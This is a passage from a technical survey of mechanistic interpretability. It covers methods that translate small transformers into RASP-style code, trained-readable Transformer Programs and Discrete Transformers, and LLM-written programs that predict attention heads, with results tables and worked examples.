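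Many of the inexact answers compute the same function as the original program. In one case, the original applied `abs(x)` to a count and the meta-model wrote `x if x > 0 else 0`. A count is never negative, so the two agree. Thurnherr and Riesen note that two such programs may compile to the same weights, in which case nobody could tell from the weights which one the programmer wrote. Agreement in function is also a fairly lenient test here. In a sample of 10,000 of the random programs, about 60 percent gave the same outputs as at least one other program in the dataset, so some of the meta-model's successes may come from functions that appeared often in its training data.

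Compiled weights are an easy case because most of them are zero and the rest form regular patterns. Each variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream, and attention is all or nothing. Compiled models also lack the layer normalization of most real transformers. Gradient descent, by contrast, produces dense weights with no visible structure. Baker tried to close this gap with two datasets. One contains compiled models whose residual streams have been compressed into fewer dimensions, so that variables have to share them. The other contains models trained from scratch to imitate a compiled model block by block. Even these models follow a RASP program by design, whereas ordinary transformers are not trained to imitate one.

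The size of the meta-model is another problem. Thurnherr and Riesen's best one has roughly a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it can translate. They also concede that a person may need minutes to work out what one of the short programs does.

### Short programs and longer inputs

Decompiling an ordinary transformer can only work if the transformer learns something like a program during training. The best reason to expect this comes from *length generalization*, which is correct behaviour on inputs longer than any seen in training. A model that has learned an algorithm should keep working on longer inputs, where patterns memorized from short ones should fail.

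In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to count from one number to another. The training sequences had at most 50 numbers, but the model counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100. A simple algorithm would explain this: look up the two endpoints, write the first, and keep adding one until the second appears. The same weights can carry out these steps for sequences of any length.

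From such cases, Zhou and colleagues formed a conjecture. A transformer that has fully learned a task on short inputs is likely to generalize to longer ones if three conditions hold:

1. A single transformer can do the task at every length.
2. The solution is simple, meaning that someone can write it in RASP-L, a restricted dialect of RASP.
3. The training data are diverse enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

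RASP-L allows only operations that transformers seem to learn easily, and each position can use only the positions before it, as in a language model. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data, which would make the conjecture true.

The known cases mostly agree with the conjecture. Counting, sorting, finding the most frequent token and copying strings without repeats all have short RASP-L programs, and transformers generalize on them. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) notes that nobody knows of such a program for addition, copying strings with repeats, or parity (whether the number of 1s is even), and transformers fail on these tasks beyond the training lengths. The lack of a known program is weak evidence, since someone may still find one. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues is more convincing.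 They changed the format of addition and parity problems so that short programs became possible, and transformers then generalized far better.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether having a short program makes a task easy to learn. A small transformer might find the solution by chance, but a large one with random initial weights probably mixes many computations chaotically until one of them begins to help. Zhou and colleagues present the conjecture as a way to predict behaviour, and do not claim that a trained model's weights resemble those of the compiled program.

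Another dialect, C-RASP, makes the conjecture more exact. Its programs count how many positions so far meet some condition and compare weighted sums of these counts, for example to check whether there have been more a's than b's. Theorists can prove which tasks C-RASP can express, and later work found that transformers generalize to longer inputs mostly on those tasks. This work, too, concerns what transformers can do and how they behave, so researchers still had to look for the programs in the weights.

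### Rewriting a transformer exactly

Huang and colleagues translate the weights of ordinarily trained transformers into D-RASP, short for Decompiled RASP. In this dialect, `select` produces numerical scores, and `aggregate` turns them into proportions with softmax, so attention can be spread unevenly, as in a real transformer. The `project` operation converts a variable into scores for the next token. Every program starts with the variables `token` and `pos`, which represent the token and its position number as vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

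The translation relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum. At the start, the stream at position i is E·token(i) + P·pos(i), where the matrices E and P hold the model's embeddings of tokens and positions. If Q and K are the matrices that turn the stream into a head's queries and keys, the dot product of query and key multiplies one sum by another, so the attention score splits into four terms:

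score(i, j) = token(i)ᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) token(j)
 + token(i)ᵀ (EᵀQᵀKP) pos(j)
 + pos(i)ᵀ (PᵀQᵀKE) token(j)
 + pos(i)ᵀ (PᵀQᵀKP) pos(j)

Each term becomes one `select` line, with the matrix in brackets as its operation. The first matrix has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry gives how strongly one token attends to another. The last matrix does the same for positions. A reader can interpret these entries directly, which they can't do with Q and K alone.

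This also removes a difficulty that MIPS had with recurrent networks, where many different sets of weights compute the same function. Rotating the residual stream changes E, Q and K, but not the product EᵀQᵀKE. The length of the program also doesn't depend on the width of the stream.

The rest of the layer follows the same pattern. Each head yields two new variables, a weighted average of the `token` vectors and a weighted average of the `pos` vectors. The MLP becomes an elementwise operation. The stream after the first layer is again a sum of known variables, each multiplied by a known matrix, so the procedure can continue with the next layer.

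Layer normalization is an obstacle to the translation. It subtracts the mean of the activations from each of them and divides the result by their standard deviation. The subtraction is linear, but the divisor depends on the whole vector, so the terms of the sum can no longer be treated separately. Huang and colleagues replace the divisor with a learned constant. The translation is exact if this replacement leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

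In practice, they accept an approximate match. As support, they cite work by Baroni and colleagues, who made language models work with linear normalization with little loss in performance. But this required fine-tuning the models, so the result doesn't show that unmodified language models meet the condition.

D-RASP is also connected to the theory of length generalization through C-RASP. Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted class of D-RASP programs computes exactly the functions that C-RASP can express. These programs don't use `pos`, they round their intermediate results, and their `select` and `project` matrices contain only logarithms of positive fractions, or minus infinity. Softmax turns the resulting scores into ordinary fractions, so checking the result of an `aggregate` amounts to comparing weighted counts.

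### From sixteen million lines to three

The number of variables in the exact program grows exponentially with depth. In the four-layer model trained to find the most frequent character, each layer has four heads, and each head produces a new version of every existing variable. The first layer's heads therefore turn 2 variables into 10, and applying a separate elementwise operation to each of these doubles the number to 20. Each later layer also multiplies the number by ten, so there are 20,000 variables after four layers.

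The number of `select` lines grows even faster, because each head needs one for every pair of variables. The fourth layer receives 2,000 variables, so its four heads need 4 × 2,000² = 16,000,000 `select` lines, about 99 percent of the 16,201,616 lines in the full translation.

Huang and colleagues never write out the full program. They first prune connections between whole heads and MLPs, and removing one connection eliminates a large group of lines. Each connection gets a gate, and closing the gate replaces what passes through it with a learned constant. This intervention shows whether the connection matters for the output. An optimizer adjusts all the gates together to close as many as possible while keeping the output probabilities close to the original model's. The researchers then prune the separate paths through the remaining components and, finally, individual `select` lines.

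Next, Huang and colleagues replace the remaining operations with named ones from a library they compiled of simple operations, called *primitives*, wherever the program still matches the model well enough. The primitive `k==q`, an identity matrix, attends to positions where the key equals the query. `k==q-1`, an identity matrix shifted by one, attends to the position just before. A primitive for MLPs sets the largest entry of a vector to 1 and the others to 0.

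In the published programs, primitives replaced 34 percent of the `select` operations, 30 percent of the `project` operations and 19 percent of the MLP operations. When no primitive fits a matrix, the researchers push its entries towards zero and whole numbers and display the result as a heatmap. For an MLP, they show sample inputs and their outputs. A person still has to work out what most operations do, although their place in the program is clear.

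A program counts as faithful if it matches the model on at least 90 percent of random inputs up to length 150. An input counts as a match only if the program's most likely next token is the same as the model's at every position where the model was trained to predict. This is a strict test for long outputs, because a single deviation makes the whole input a mismatch. But a program can pass while being wrong on one input in ten, and Huang and colleagues say they chose the threshold by common sense. They vary how strongly their method favors short programs and select the shortest program that passes.

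The later steps can reduce accuracy somewhat. Averaged over all decompiled models, the match stays at about 95 percent when primitives are added. But it fell from 94 to 86 percent for one counting program, and from 92 to 80 percent for one that finds the more common bit in each of three interleaved strings. For both tasks, a model with a different architecture gave a program that stayed above 90 percent.

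### Three extracted programs

The program for the most frequent character, apart from a rule that ignores marker tokens, is:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty selector `s=[]` gives every position so far the same weight, so `a1` holds the relative frequency of each token. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the input is o b r o, between a start marker and a separator. At the separator, `a1` is 2/6 for o and 1/6 for b, r and each of the two markers. The second line uses each character's frequency as its score, so o scores highest. Like the RASP program for the fraction of x's, the first line computes relative frequency, but for all characters at once.

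For copying a string without repeats, the central lines are:

```
s1      = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1      = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2      = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2      = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
```

Suppose the input is 14 23 6 9 and the model has already written 14 23. At each position, `a1` holds the previous token, so where the input has 6, `a1` is 23. The current token is also 23, so `s2` selects that position, and `a2` retrieves the 6. This is the induction mechanism, and also the program Zhou and colleagues had proposed for the task. Special rules for the separator start the copying, and a constant that favours the end marker stops it when no other token scores highly.

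The third program handles brackets nested up to four deep, with a as the opening bracket and b as the closing one. At each step, the model has to name every symbol that may come next:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The sigmoid function gives a separate yes or no for each symbol. The second line contains the actual rules, which Huang and colleagues worked out from sample inputs because no primitive fitted:

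- An a may follow if the frequency of a minus that of b is less than four times the frequency of the start marker.
- A b may follow if a has been more frequent than b.
- The string may end if both have been equally frequent.

The first rule shows how a model that computes only averages can measure depth. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its frequency is one divided by the number of tokens so far, which gives a unit for converting frequencies back into counts. After the start marker and a a a a, the frequencies are 1/5 for the marker, 4/5 for a and 0 for b. The difference between the frequencies of a and b is 4/5, which is not less than the limit of 4 × 1/5, so a fifth a is not allowed. After one b, the difference is 3/6 and the limit is 4/6, so another a may follow.

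Some extracted programs are simpler than this. For strings of some a's, then some b's, and so on up to e, the current symbol alone determines what may come next. The extracted program has no `aggregate` line and is in effect a small lookup table.

### Which models the method could decompile

Huang and colleagues trained small models in the style of GPT-2, with one, two or four layers and up to four heads per layer. Each learned a single task on inputs of up to 50 tokens, and the researchers then tested it on lengths from 51 to 150. They assigned the training inputs random starting positions so that the model also learned the position embeddings it would need for longer inputs. There were 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. For each, they tried many settings and kept the model that generalized best:

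| | Generalized to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalize | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were addition, parity and copying strings with repeats, the same tasks for which no short RASP-L program is known.

Whether the method can decompile a model seems to depend more on how well the model generalizes to longer inputs than on its size. For copying without repeats, the method decompiled a two-layer model with one head per layer, which scored 99 percent on lengths from 101 to 150. It failed on a four-layer model with four heads per layer, which was perfect on the training lengths but scored zero on the longest inputs. For finding the most frequent character, a model of that larger size did generalize, and the method decompiled it.

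When ten models were trained for each task with different random seeds, length generalization was a good but imperfect guide to whether the method would work. For sorting and for finding the most frequent character, all ten models generalized and the method decompiled all ten. For copying strings in which only pairs of neighbouring tokens are unique, all ten generalized but the method decompiled only seven. On the three interleaved strings, none of the ten passed the test for length generalization, yet the method decompiled two.

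The same experiment shows an advantage of programs over wiring diagrams. Pruning the ten models for the most-frequent-character task left seven different sets of connections, but all ten models yielded the same program, because the code doesn't specify which head or layer performs each step.

### What a failure means

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures on models that don't generalize to the models themselves, which probably rely on heuristics that no short program captures. The test may also explain some of the failures. A program has to match the model on lengths up to 150, but these models often produce wrong and erratic outputs beyond length 50, so the program would have to reproduce those errors too.

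To check this, they took six models that were nearly perfect on the training lengths but failed on the longest inputs, and compared each model with its program only on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Three of the six could now be decompiled. Decompiling these three had failed earlier because of their behaviour on long inputs, which the new programs don't reproduce and so can't explain. The method still failed on the other three, even though those models gave the right answer almost every time. These three are the better evidence that a transformer can solve a task without a short program inside it.

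The five formal languages on which models generalized but decompilation failed are harder to interpret. In all five cases, making layer normalization linear broke the match. For one of them, the language of brackets nested up to three deep, the model was correct on every test input at every length. A short program for this task certainly exists, because changing the four in the program above to a three produces one. The method also succeeded for depths two, four and twelve. The failed decompilation doesn't establish whether this particular model does something more complicated or uses the division in layer normalization as a step of a simple algorithm that D-RASP can't express.

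Another of the five is a language of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. According to the theory, C-RASP can't express this language, so the failure was expected. The model still scored 100 percent at all lengths, perhaps because the random test strings included few hard cases.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a short program when normalization can't be made linear or when an MLP can't be split into parts with one input each. When they pruned the failed models with the original normalization kept, most still needed a large share of their connections to reach a 90 percent match. This makes a hidden short program less likely but doesn't rule one out, since dividing the network into different parts might have revealed one.

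D-RASP decompilation is also harder than automaton extraction. It succeeded on only three of the seven Tomita languages, while the query method recovered automata for all seven from recurrent networks. Three of the other four transformers had not generalized well enough in the first place. But a successful decompilation reveals more about the steps inside the network, because every line of a D-RASP program has to come from the transformer's own heads, MLPs and embeddings. The query method needs only the network's classifications to build its automaton.

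All of these models are tiny and do one task each. Like GPT-2, they use absolute positions, with a learned embedding for each position. Most current language models encode positions differently, but Huang and colleagues chose this design because the theory of length generalization is most developed for it. A program that uses `pos` covers only the positions for which the model has embeddings. Many of the extracted programs don't use `pos` and could in principle run on inputs of any length.

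Huang and colleagues don't expect a whole language model to have a short RASP program, because its training data are too varied. They consider it plausible that such a model contains short programs for individual tasks, and the induction heads found in real language models are some evidence for this, but they have not yet tried to extract such a program.

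## What changes when a network is trained to be readable as code?

D-RASP decompilation fails when a trained network doesn't fit the form of a program, for instance because its layer normalization can't be made linear. Researchers can avoid such obstacles by constraining the network before training so that any weights it learns can be translated into code. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduced a modified transformer of this kind, called a Transformer Program.

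### Named variables and discrete attention

A Transformer Program reserves a separate part of the residual stream for each output, as Tracr does for compiled programs, instead of adding all outputs together. Each part works like a named variable. The stream starts with the variables `tokens` and `positions`, and every attention head or MLP adds another. Most variables are categorical, meaning they take one of k values. For each of its inputs, a component has a selector that picks exactly one variable, so components can't blend variables.

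Each attention head uses one variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for its values. A table called a predicate maps each query value to the one key value that matches it. The head attends to the nearest matching position, or to the first token if there is no match, and copies the value from there. A second type of head counts the matches instead. Each MLP reads two variables and is equivalent to a lookup table. A linear classifier then adds up the variables' scores for each possible answer.

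Friedman and colleagues illustrate the design with sequences such as a1b2b2a, where the network has to output the number that followed the last letter earlier on, here 1. A network with two layers of one head each learned this perfectly. Condensed and with clearer names, its program is:

```python
def previous(q_pos, k_pos):
    if q_pos == 2: return k_pos == 1
    if q_pos == 3: return k_pos == 2
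    ...                                # a branch for each position

def same(token, before):
    if token == "a": return before == "a"
    if token == "b": return before == "b"
    ...                                # a branch for each letter

before = aggregate(select_closest(positions, positions, previous), tokens)
answer = aggregate(select_closest(before, tokens, same), tokens)
```

For the induction mechanism, D-RASP expresses the step to the previous position as `k==q-1`, while a Transformer Program lists the positions one by one. The Transformer Program's code therefore gets longer as the maximum input length grows, and it doesn't cover inputs beyond that length.

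### Training with soft choices

Gradient descent makes small adjustments, but a selector can't switch from one variable to another by a small amount. During training, the network therefore assigns a probability to every option and computes with random blends of the options. A temperature setting controls how evenly the options mix. Friedman and colleagues lower it from 3 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the data, until each blend is almost entirely one option. They then keep the most probable option for each choice and convert the result to Python automatically.

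The Python program computes the same function as the discretized network, so the 90 percent threshold that Huang and colleagues use is unnecessary. But the program can differ a lot from the soft network used during training. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained one such network on addition. Partway through training, the soft version got 90.5 percent of complete answers right, while the program extracted then got only 14.2 percent right. Further training at lower temperatures didn't preserve the soft network's accuracy either, and the run ended at 56.1 percent.

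### Accuracy and program length

Friedman and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks from the original RASP paper. Inputs had at most 8 tokens, or 16 for the two bracket tasks. They measured the share of individual output tokens that were correct. Lee and colleagues later trained their own models on the same tasks and also measured the share of complete answers without any error. The table shows the best model for each task:

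| Task | Correct tokens, Friedman and colleagues (%) | Correct complete answers, Lee and colleagues (%) | Lines of code, Friedman and colleagues | Lines after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the input | 99.79 | 99.79 | 1,893 | 713 |
| Count how often each token occurs (histogram) | 100 | 100 | 324 | 160 |
| Count the distinct tokens that occur equally often (double histogram) | 98.40 | 97.45 | 1,309 | 423 |
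| Sort | 99.83 | 100 | 1,503 | 635 |
| List the distinct tokens by frequency | 75.69 | 16.45 | 1,880 | 666 |
| Check one kind of bracket | 99.30 | 98.60 | 9,975 | 892 |
| Check two kinds of brackets | 99.09 | 95.75 | 5,406 | 733 |

Accuracy on single tokens can be misleading. In frequency ranking, the model that got 82.89 percent of its tokens right got only 16.45 percent of complete answers right.

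The programs are also much longer than hand-written ones. Reversal and sorting have RASP solutions with two layers and one head, but the best of the trained models used three layers of eight heads. In a smaller sorting program of about 300 lines, Friedman and colleagues found many separate heuristics. For example, one head checks for a 1 when filling the early places and for a 4 when filling most of the later ones. If it finds the number, it makes it a more likely answer there.

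### The cost in performance

Standard transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most of these tasks. The exceptions were the two histogram tasks, perhaps because Transformer Programs have counting built in. When Friedman and colleagues doubled the vocabulary and the maximum length to 16, both kinds of network got worse, but the programs declined faster. In the hardest setting, the programs were more than 50 percentage points behind standard transformers.

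Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training procedure, because they could write a perfect Transformer Program by hand for many of these tasks. Reversal, for example, takes three steps: find the position of the end marker, subtract the current position, and copy the token at the resulting position. A two-layer network trained from random settings on inputs of up to 16 tokens reached only about 24 percent accuracy. They then set the attention heads' choices and the MLP's choice of inputs by hand and trained the rest. Two of three runs reached 99.9 percent and the third 80.8 percent. Accuracy was still about 95 percent when the MLP's choice of inputs was learned too. But it stayed below 45 percent when training had to find which variables either head reads, or what the second head looks for, so gradient descent evidently has trouble finding the right attention patterns.

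In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a transformer's weights in code, test the result and revise it, without using gradient descent. The transformers written by Claude Opus 5.5 reached 100 percent accuracy on new examples in all 26 runs, which covered 13 algorithmic tasks such as sorting and multiplication. The smallest perfect transformers had a median of 166 parameters. These results show that small, readable transformers exist for such tasks, but not what Friedman and colleagues' design can express, because the networks don't follow that design. The language model mostly implemented textbook algorithms, so this approach is less useful for tasks with no known algorithm.

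The loss in performance looks smaller on language tasks. For finding names of people, places and organisations in news text, the best Transformer Program had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed names and false alarms) of 76.1. A standard transformer scored 70.5, and giving each word its most common label scored 66.2. On four text classification datasets, Transformer Programs were at most 3 points behind the standard transformer and slightly ahead on two. But on three of the four, a baseline that ignores word order came within about a point of the program, so these datasets hardly test whether a model can process sentence structure. The standard transformers were also small and, apart from ready-made word vectors, trained only on each task's own data, so the results are weak evidence of how much performance a large language model would lose under such constraints.

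### Adaptive Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, try to close the gap with three changes. As the temperature falls, training shifts from softmax, which gives unlikely options small positive weights, to a function that sets those weights to exactly zero. Categorical heads can combine yes-or-no matching with graded scores, relying more on the scores when the match is uncertain. Counting heads also receive positional information.

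In their tests, accuracy on frequency ranking rose from 76.4 to 80.8 percent, and the program shrank from 1,334 to 894 lines. On the double histogram task, accuracy rose from 66.8 to 91.8 percent, but the comparison model may have been a poor one, since Friedman and colleagues had already reported 98.4 percent for the original method. Results on this task also vary widely between training runs. In one set of five runs by Lee and colleagues, the final share of correct complete answers ranged from 32 to 100 percent, although all five soft networks had at some point exceeded 99.8 percent.

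Lee and colleagues also built their own version of the adaptive method for frequency ranking. It averaged 65.0 percent of tokens correct, against 81.8 percent for the original method, and was worse with every random seed. Their version may differ in details from the published adaptive method, but the improvement is evidently not easy to reproduce.

It is also hard to tell whether the shorter programs are more readable. The published examples contain only yes-or-no predicates, without the graded scores or the mechanism that mixes them in, so it is unclear whether the code fully describes the trained network. Lai-Dang and colleagues also count lines by their own rule, which covers branches and certain function calls, so their line counts aren't comparable with those in the table above.

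### The Discrete Transformer

Transformer Programs work with categories and counts, which makes arithmetic awkward. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the separate variables but makes each one a single number, whole or fractional. In its Discrete Transformer, each attention head only copies one number from one position. Small MLPs, called sub-MLPs, do the arithmetic, usually reading two numbers and outputting one. The network's answer is a weighted sum of all its variables. As in the adaptive method, the choices of inputs and positions start soft and harden as the temperature falls.

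The researchers infer what each part does from its behaviour on sample data, because the weights don't translate directly into code. For each attention head, they test two hypotheses: that it attends a fixed number of positions back, or that it selects the largest or smallest number in a recent window. They found that the heads that fit neither pattern had no real effect on the answer. For each sub-MLP, they use symbolic regression, as MIPS does. To assemble the program, they start from the output, drop variables with very small weights, and replace each remaining variable with its definition until only inputs are left.

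### An example: the parity of two bits

In the task `parity_last2`, the network reads a string of bits and outputs 1 whenever exactly one of the last two bits is 1. Let a be the current bit and b the one before it. In the trained network, both attention heads pass the test for looking one position back, so V1 and V2 both equal b. The input itself is V0 = a. Symbolic regression on a sub-MLP gives V3, and the output weights complete the program:

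V3 = 3.57 · (V1 − 0.41) · (V0 − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56 · V3 + 0.17 · V0 + 0.07 · V1 + 0.10 · V2

Multiplying out the first line gives V3 = 3.57ab − 1.46a − 1.46b − 0.01. Substituting this into the second gives

output = 0.99a + 0.99b − 2.00ab + 0.01.

The small deviations come from rounding the printed coefficients to two decimals. Zhang and colleagues simplify the result to a + b − 2ab, which is exactly the parity of two bits. Even the rounded program gives the right answers:

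| a | b | V3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.47 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.47 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | −0.01 |

The formula for V3 describes the sub-MLP's outputs but not how it computes them. Instead of multiplying a by b, the sub-MLP forms weighted sums of the two and applies a simple nonlinear function. On this task it receives only four different pairs of inputs, so any formula that gives the right values for those four would fit equally well. The variables and the connections between them come from the network, but the arithmetic inside each step is a formula fitted to that step's outputs.

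### Results on the task suite

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 24 tasks with whole numbers, mostly from the MIPS benchmark. The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20, compared with 21 for MIPS. The tasks suit both methods because they left out tasks whose rules can't be written with the available operations.

The four failures were simulating motion in a magnetic field (2 percent accuracy), dividing a binary number by three (67 percent), checking balanced parentheses (98 percent) and binary addition (99 percent). In each case, the program's error was about as large as the network's, so the network had not fully learned the task and the extraction added little error.

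The Discrete Transformer's clearest advance over MIPS is on five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS can't handle, such as an exponential moving average and a damped oscillator. Its programs for these tasks had typical errors between 0.0000004 and 0.009.

Researchers can also steer which algorithm the network learns. To find the larger of two numbers, a and b, it normally learns to compute b + ReLU(a − b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When Zhang and colleagues removed the sub-MLPs, the network learned to copy the larger number with an attention head instead.

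Many of the programs work only for one input length. All sequences in the main experiments had ten items. The program for a running total adds the current value to the one nine places back, which is the next number to add when there are ten inputs. With twenty inputs, the program would add the wrong number.

### Which network the program explains

A program obtained this way describes a network designed to be readable as code, so it doesn't show how an ordinary transformer does the same task. Huang and colleagues' ordinary sorting model repeatedly looks for the next larger number, whereas Friedman and colleagues' program combines many heuristics about which numbers tend to appear where. The two models also differed in input length and output format, but the constraints themselves can rule out a solution. A Discrete Transformer head can copy from only one position, so it can't run the three-line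 program for the most frequent character, which averages over all positions. Zhang and colleagues had to allow soft attention again for a task that requires an average. They acknowledge that the design "trades expressivity for interpretability", and that combining information from many positions may require more layers as inputs get longer.

Training a network to be readable as code can't explain an existing language model without training a replacement, and no one has trained a competitive one under such constraints. This limitation matters less to someone who can choose the network, for example to find a formula in scientific data. Weight-sparse transformers, which keep most weights at zero, are a less constrained alternative that yields small circuits instead of code.

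### Do the programs stay readable as they grow?

Friedman and colleagues say that a reader can always trace how information flows and step through the code with a debugger, but that a program for a complex task is better understood as a collection of separate rules than as one algorithm. They concede that the programs "can still be complicated and non-intuitive". They also tried letting each query value match several key values, which would make sorting easier to express, but performance stayed about the same and the programs became harder to understand. Lai-Dang and colleagues also acknowledge that complex code can be hard for people to understand, and suggest summarising or visualising it.

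Lee and colleagues used the readable code of a histogram program to find and fix an error. The program had a perfect test score but output six when given seven 4s. Its code showed that it had counted the 4s correctly. The classifier had no label for seven because no training example had required that answer. After the researchers added examples with larger counts, all five retrained models were correct on every one of the 335,922 possible inputs.

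Lee and colleagues had less success understanding frequency ranking. They studied two programs, each with over 2,000 lines and 96 attention heads and MLPs. For the input 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, the correct ranking is 4 3 1, but one program output 4 4 1. They traced the error to a head that correctly counts four 4s. The classifier uses this count to lower the score of the right answer, 3, by 8.6 points and that of the wrong answer, 4, by only 1.4. This explains one mistake on one input, but they could not recover the full algorithm of either program, even though they could read every line.

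Some of the growth is redundancy. In a Discrete Transformer with four layers, each with four heads and four sub-MLPs, the program for adding the last two numbers had 78 lines because several parts had learned the same thing. A penalty on the output weights cut that program to 22 lines and one that simulates a spring from 96 to 34. Zhang and colleagues show this only for tasks with short solutions, and leave larger models and more complex tasks to future work.

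Line counts are a crude measure of readability. Mehta and colleagues test it more directly by having a language model describe a network in at most 200 words, then asking a fresh session to rebuild the network from the description alone. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks were fully accurate, but this alone proves little because the model can solve these tasks without a description. Networks rebuilt from a description had on average 1.7 times as many parameters as the originals, while those built without one had about 2,000 times as many. Judging by these sizes, the descriptions conveyed much of the original design, at least to another language model. Mehta and colleagues did not run the same test with human readers.

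## Can code replace parts of a language model or imitate its behaviour?

Nobody has yet translated a whole existing language model into a program. Researchers have written code for single attention heads, found a formula for the vectors a model computes, and fitted programs to a model's answers. Each approach still relies on the network's weights for part of the computation.

### Programs that predict attention

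Hayes and colleagues have a language model write Python functions that predict where an attention head looks. A function receives only the text and returns the head's attention pattern, the table A(i, j) of how strongly each position attends to each other position. The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on simple stories from a dataset called TinyStories and record each head's attention patterns.
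2. Pick out the largest 2.5 percent of the attention weights and list them in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.
3. Ask a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, for a function that reproduces the pattern, and score the function against the real patterns. Code that doesn't run scores zero.
4. Show the language model the sentences on which its function did best and worst, ask for one revision, and keep whichever version scores higher on new sentences.
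5. For each head, try all the programs written for any head of the same model and choose the best.

The simplest functions look like this one, which sends all attention to the first token:

```python
def predict_attention(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    A[:, 0] = 1
    return A
```

The score is an overlap measure called intersection over union. For each pair of positions, it takes the smaller and the larger of the real and the predicted weight, then divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a text has two tokens. The first can attend only to itself. The second gives 70 percent of its attention to the first token and 30 percent to itself, while the function above predicts 100 and 0:

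| From → to | Head | Program | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 → 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 2 → 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Sum | | | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The overlap is 1.7/2.3, or about 74 percent. This score is stricter than the share of attention the program put in the right place, which is 85 percent (1.7 out of 2).

Hayes and colleagues ended up with 1,664 programs, one for each head in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, for about $150 in model calls. BERT, which reads text in both directions, was the hardest to fit, and most of its heads had low scores. The averages for the other three models were:

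| Model | Heads | Program written for the head | Best program in the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 46% | 69% |
| TinyLlama | 704 | 28% | 74% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | not measured | 79% |

The figures in the last column may be too high. An appendix to the same study lists averages of 61 percent for GPT-2 and 67 percent for TinyLlama, and the abstract gives 70 percent as the highest median.

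A language model wrote each program after studying one head's attention, but the best program for 95.8 percent of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 percent of those in TinyLlama was written for a different head. General programs that fit many heads do better, and many of these are very simple. In GPT-2, programs that attend mainly to the first token fit a substantial fraction of the heads. Hayes and colleagues compare their programs with random and uniform attention, which score much lower, but not with a single program that always picks the first token, so it is unclear how much the more elaborate programs add.

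### Running the model with code inside

A program with high overlap may still miss information the rest of the model uses. Hayes and colleagues therefore used the programs as *surrogates*, running each model with code in place of some of its heads. They replaced the heads with the highest overlap first. When they replaced 25 percent of the heads, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16 percent on average. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, the models did about as well as before with up to 30 or 40 percent of their heads replaced. With only 200 questions per set, sampling error alone is about three percentage points, so the test could miss small losses.

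The surrogate program replaces only a head's attention pattern A. The network's own weights W_V and W_O still determine what information the head moves and in what form. Two heads that both attend to the previous token could therefore share a program even if one copied the token's identity and the other copied only whether it was capitalised. The MLP layers also run unchanged.

The program starts from the raw text, while the head computes its attention from vectors that earlier layers have built up. Some programs can use spaCy, a software library whose own trained models label parts of speech and grammatical relations. Such a program may correctly predict that a verb attends to its subject without explaining how the network finds the subject.

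### Would deleting the heads do as little harm?

If a model barely needs a head, almost any replacement will seem to work. Hayes and colleagues checked for this by deleting the same heads in the same order, setting their output to zero. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs at every level they tested. In TinyLlama, deletion and replacement did equally little harm until about a quarter of the heads had been deleted or replaced.

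The question-answering results are weaker evidence that the programs imitate the heads. In GPT-2, deleting heads gave nearly the same scores as replacing them with programs until about half the heads had been deleted or replaced. In TinyLlama, this held until about a third. For these two models, the finding that 30 to 40 percent of heads can be replaced mostly shows that the tests don't depend on those heads.

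Hayes and colleagues suspect that the first heads they replaced are largely *attention sinks*. Softmax forces every head to attend to something, so a head with nothing useful to copy can direct its attention to the first token, where it has little effect. Such heads are easy to describe in code, and removing them does little harm. This may partly explain why the study found that replacing a head raises perplexity less when its program fits better.

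In a second control, Hayes and colleagues gave each head a program from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends by position. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000 percent by the time they had changed 5 to 10 percent of the heads. The choice of program clearly matters, but this control is easier to beat than deletion because a wrong program feeds misleading information into the model.

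The best evidence for the programs therefore comes from the heads replaced later, because deleting those heads harms the model more than replacing them with code. The programs preserve part of what these heads contribute. But the programs also fit less well further down the list, and a substantial fraction of heads have an overlap below 60 percent.

### A formula for what the vectors contain

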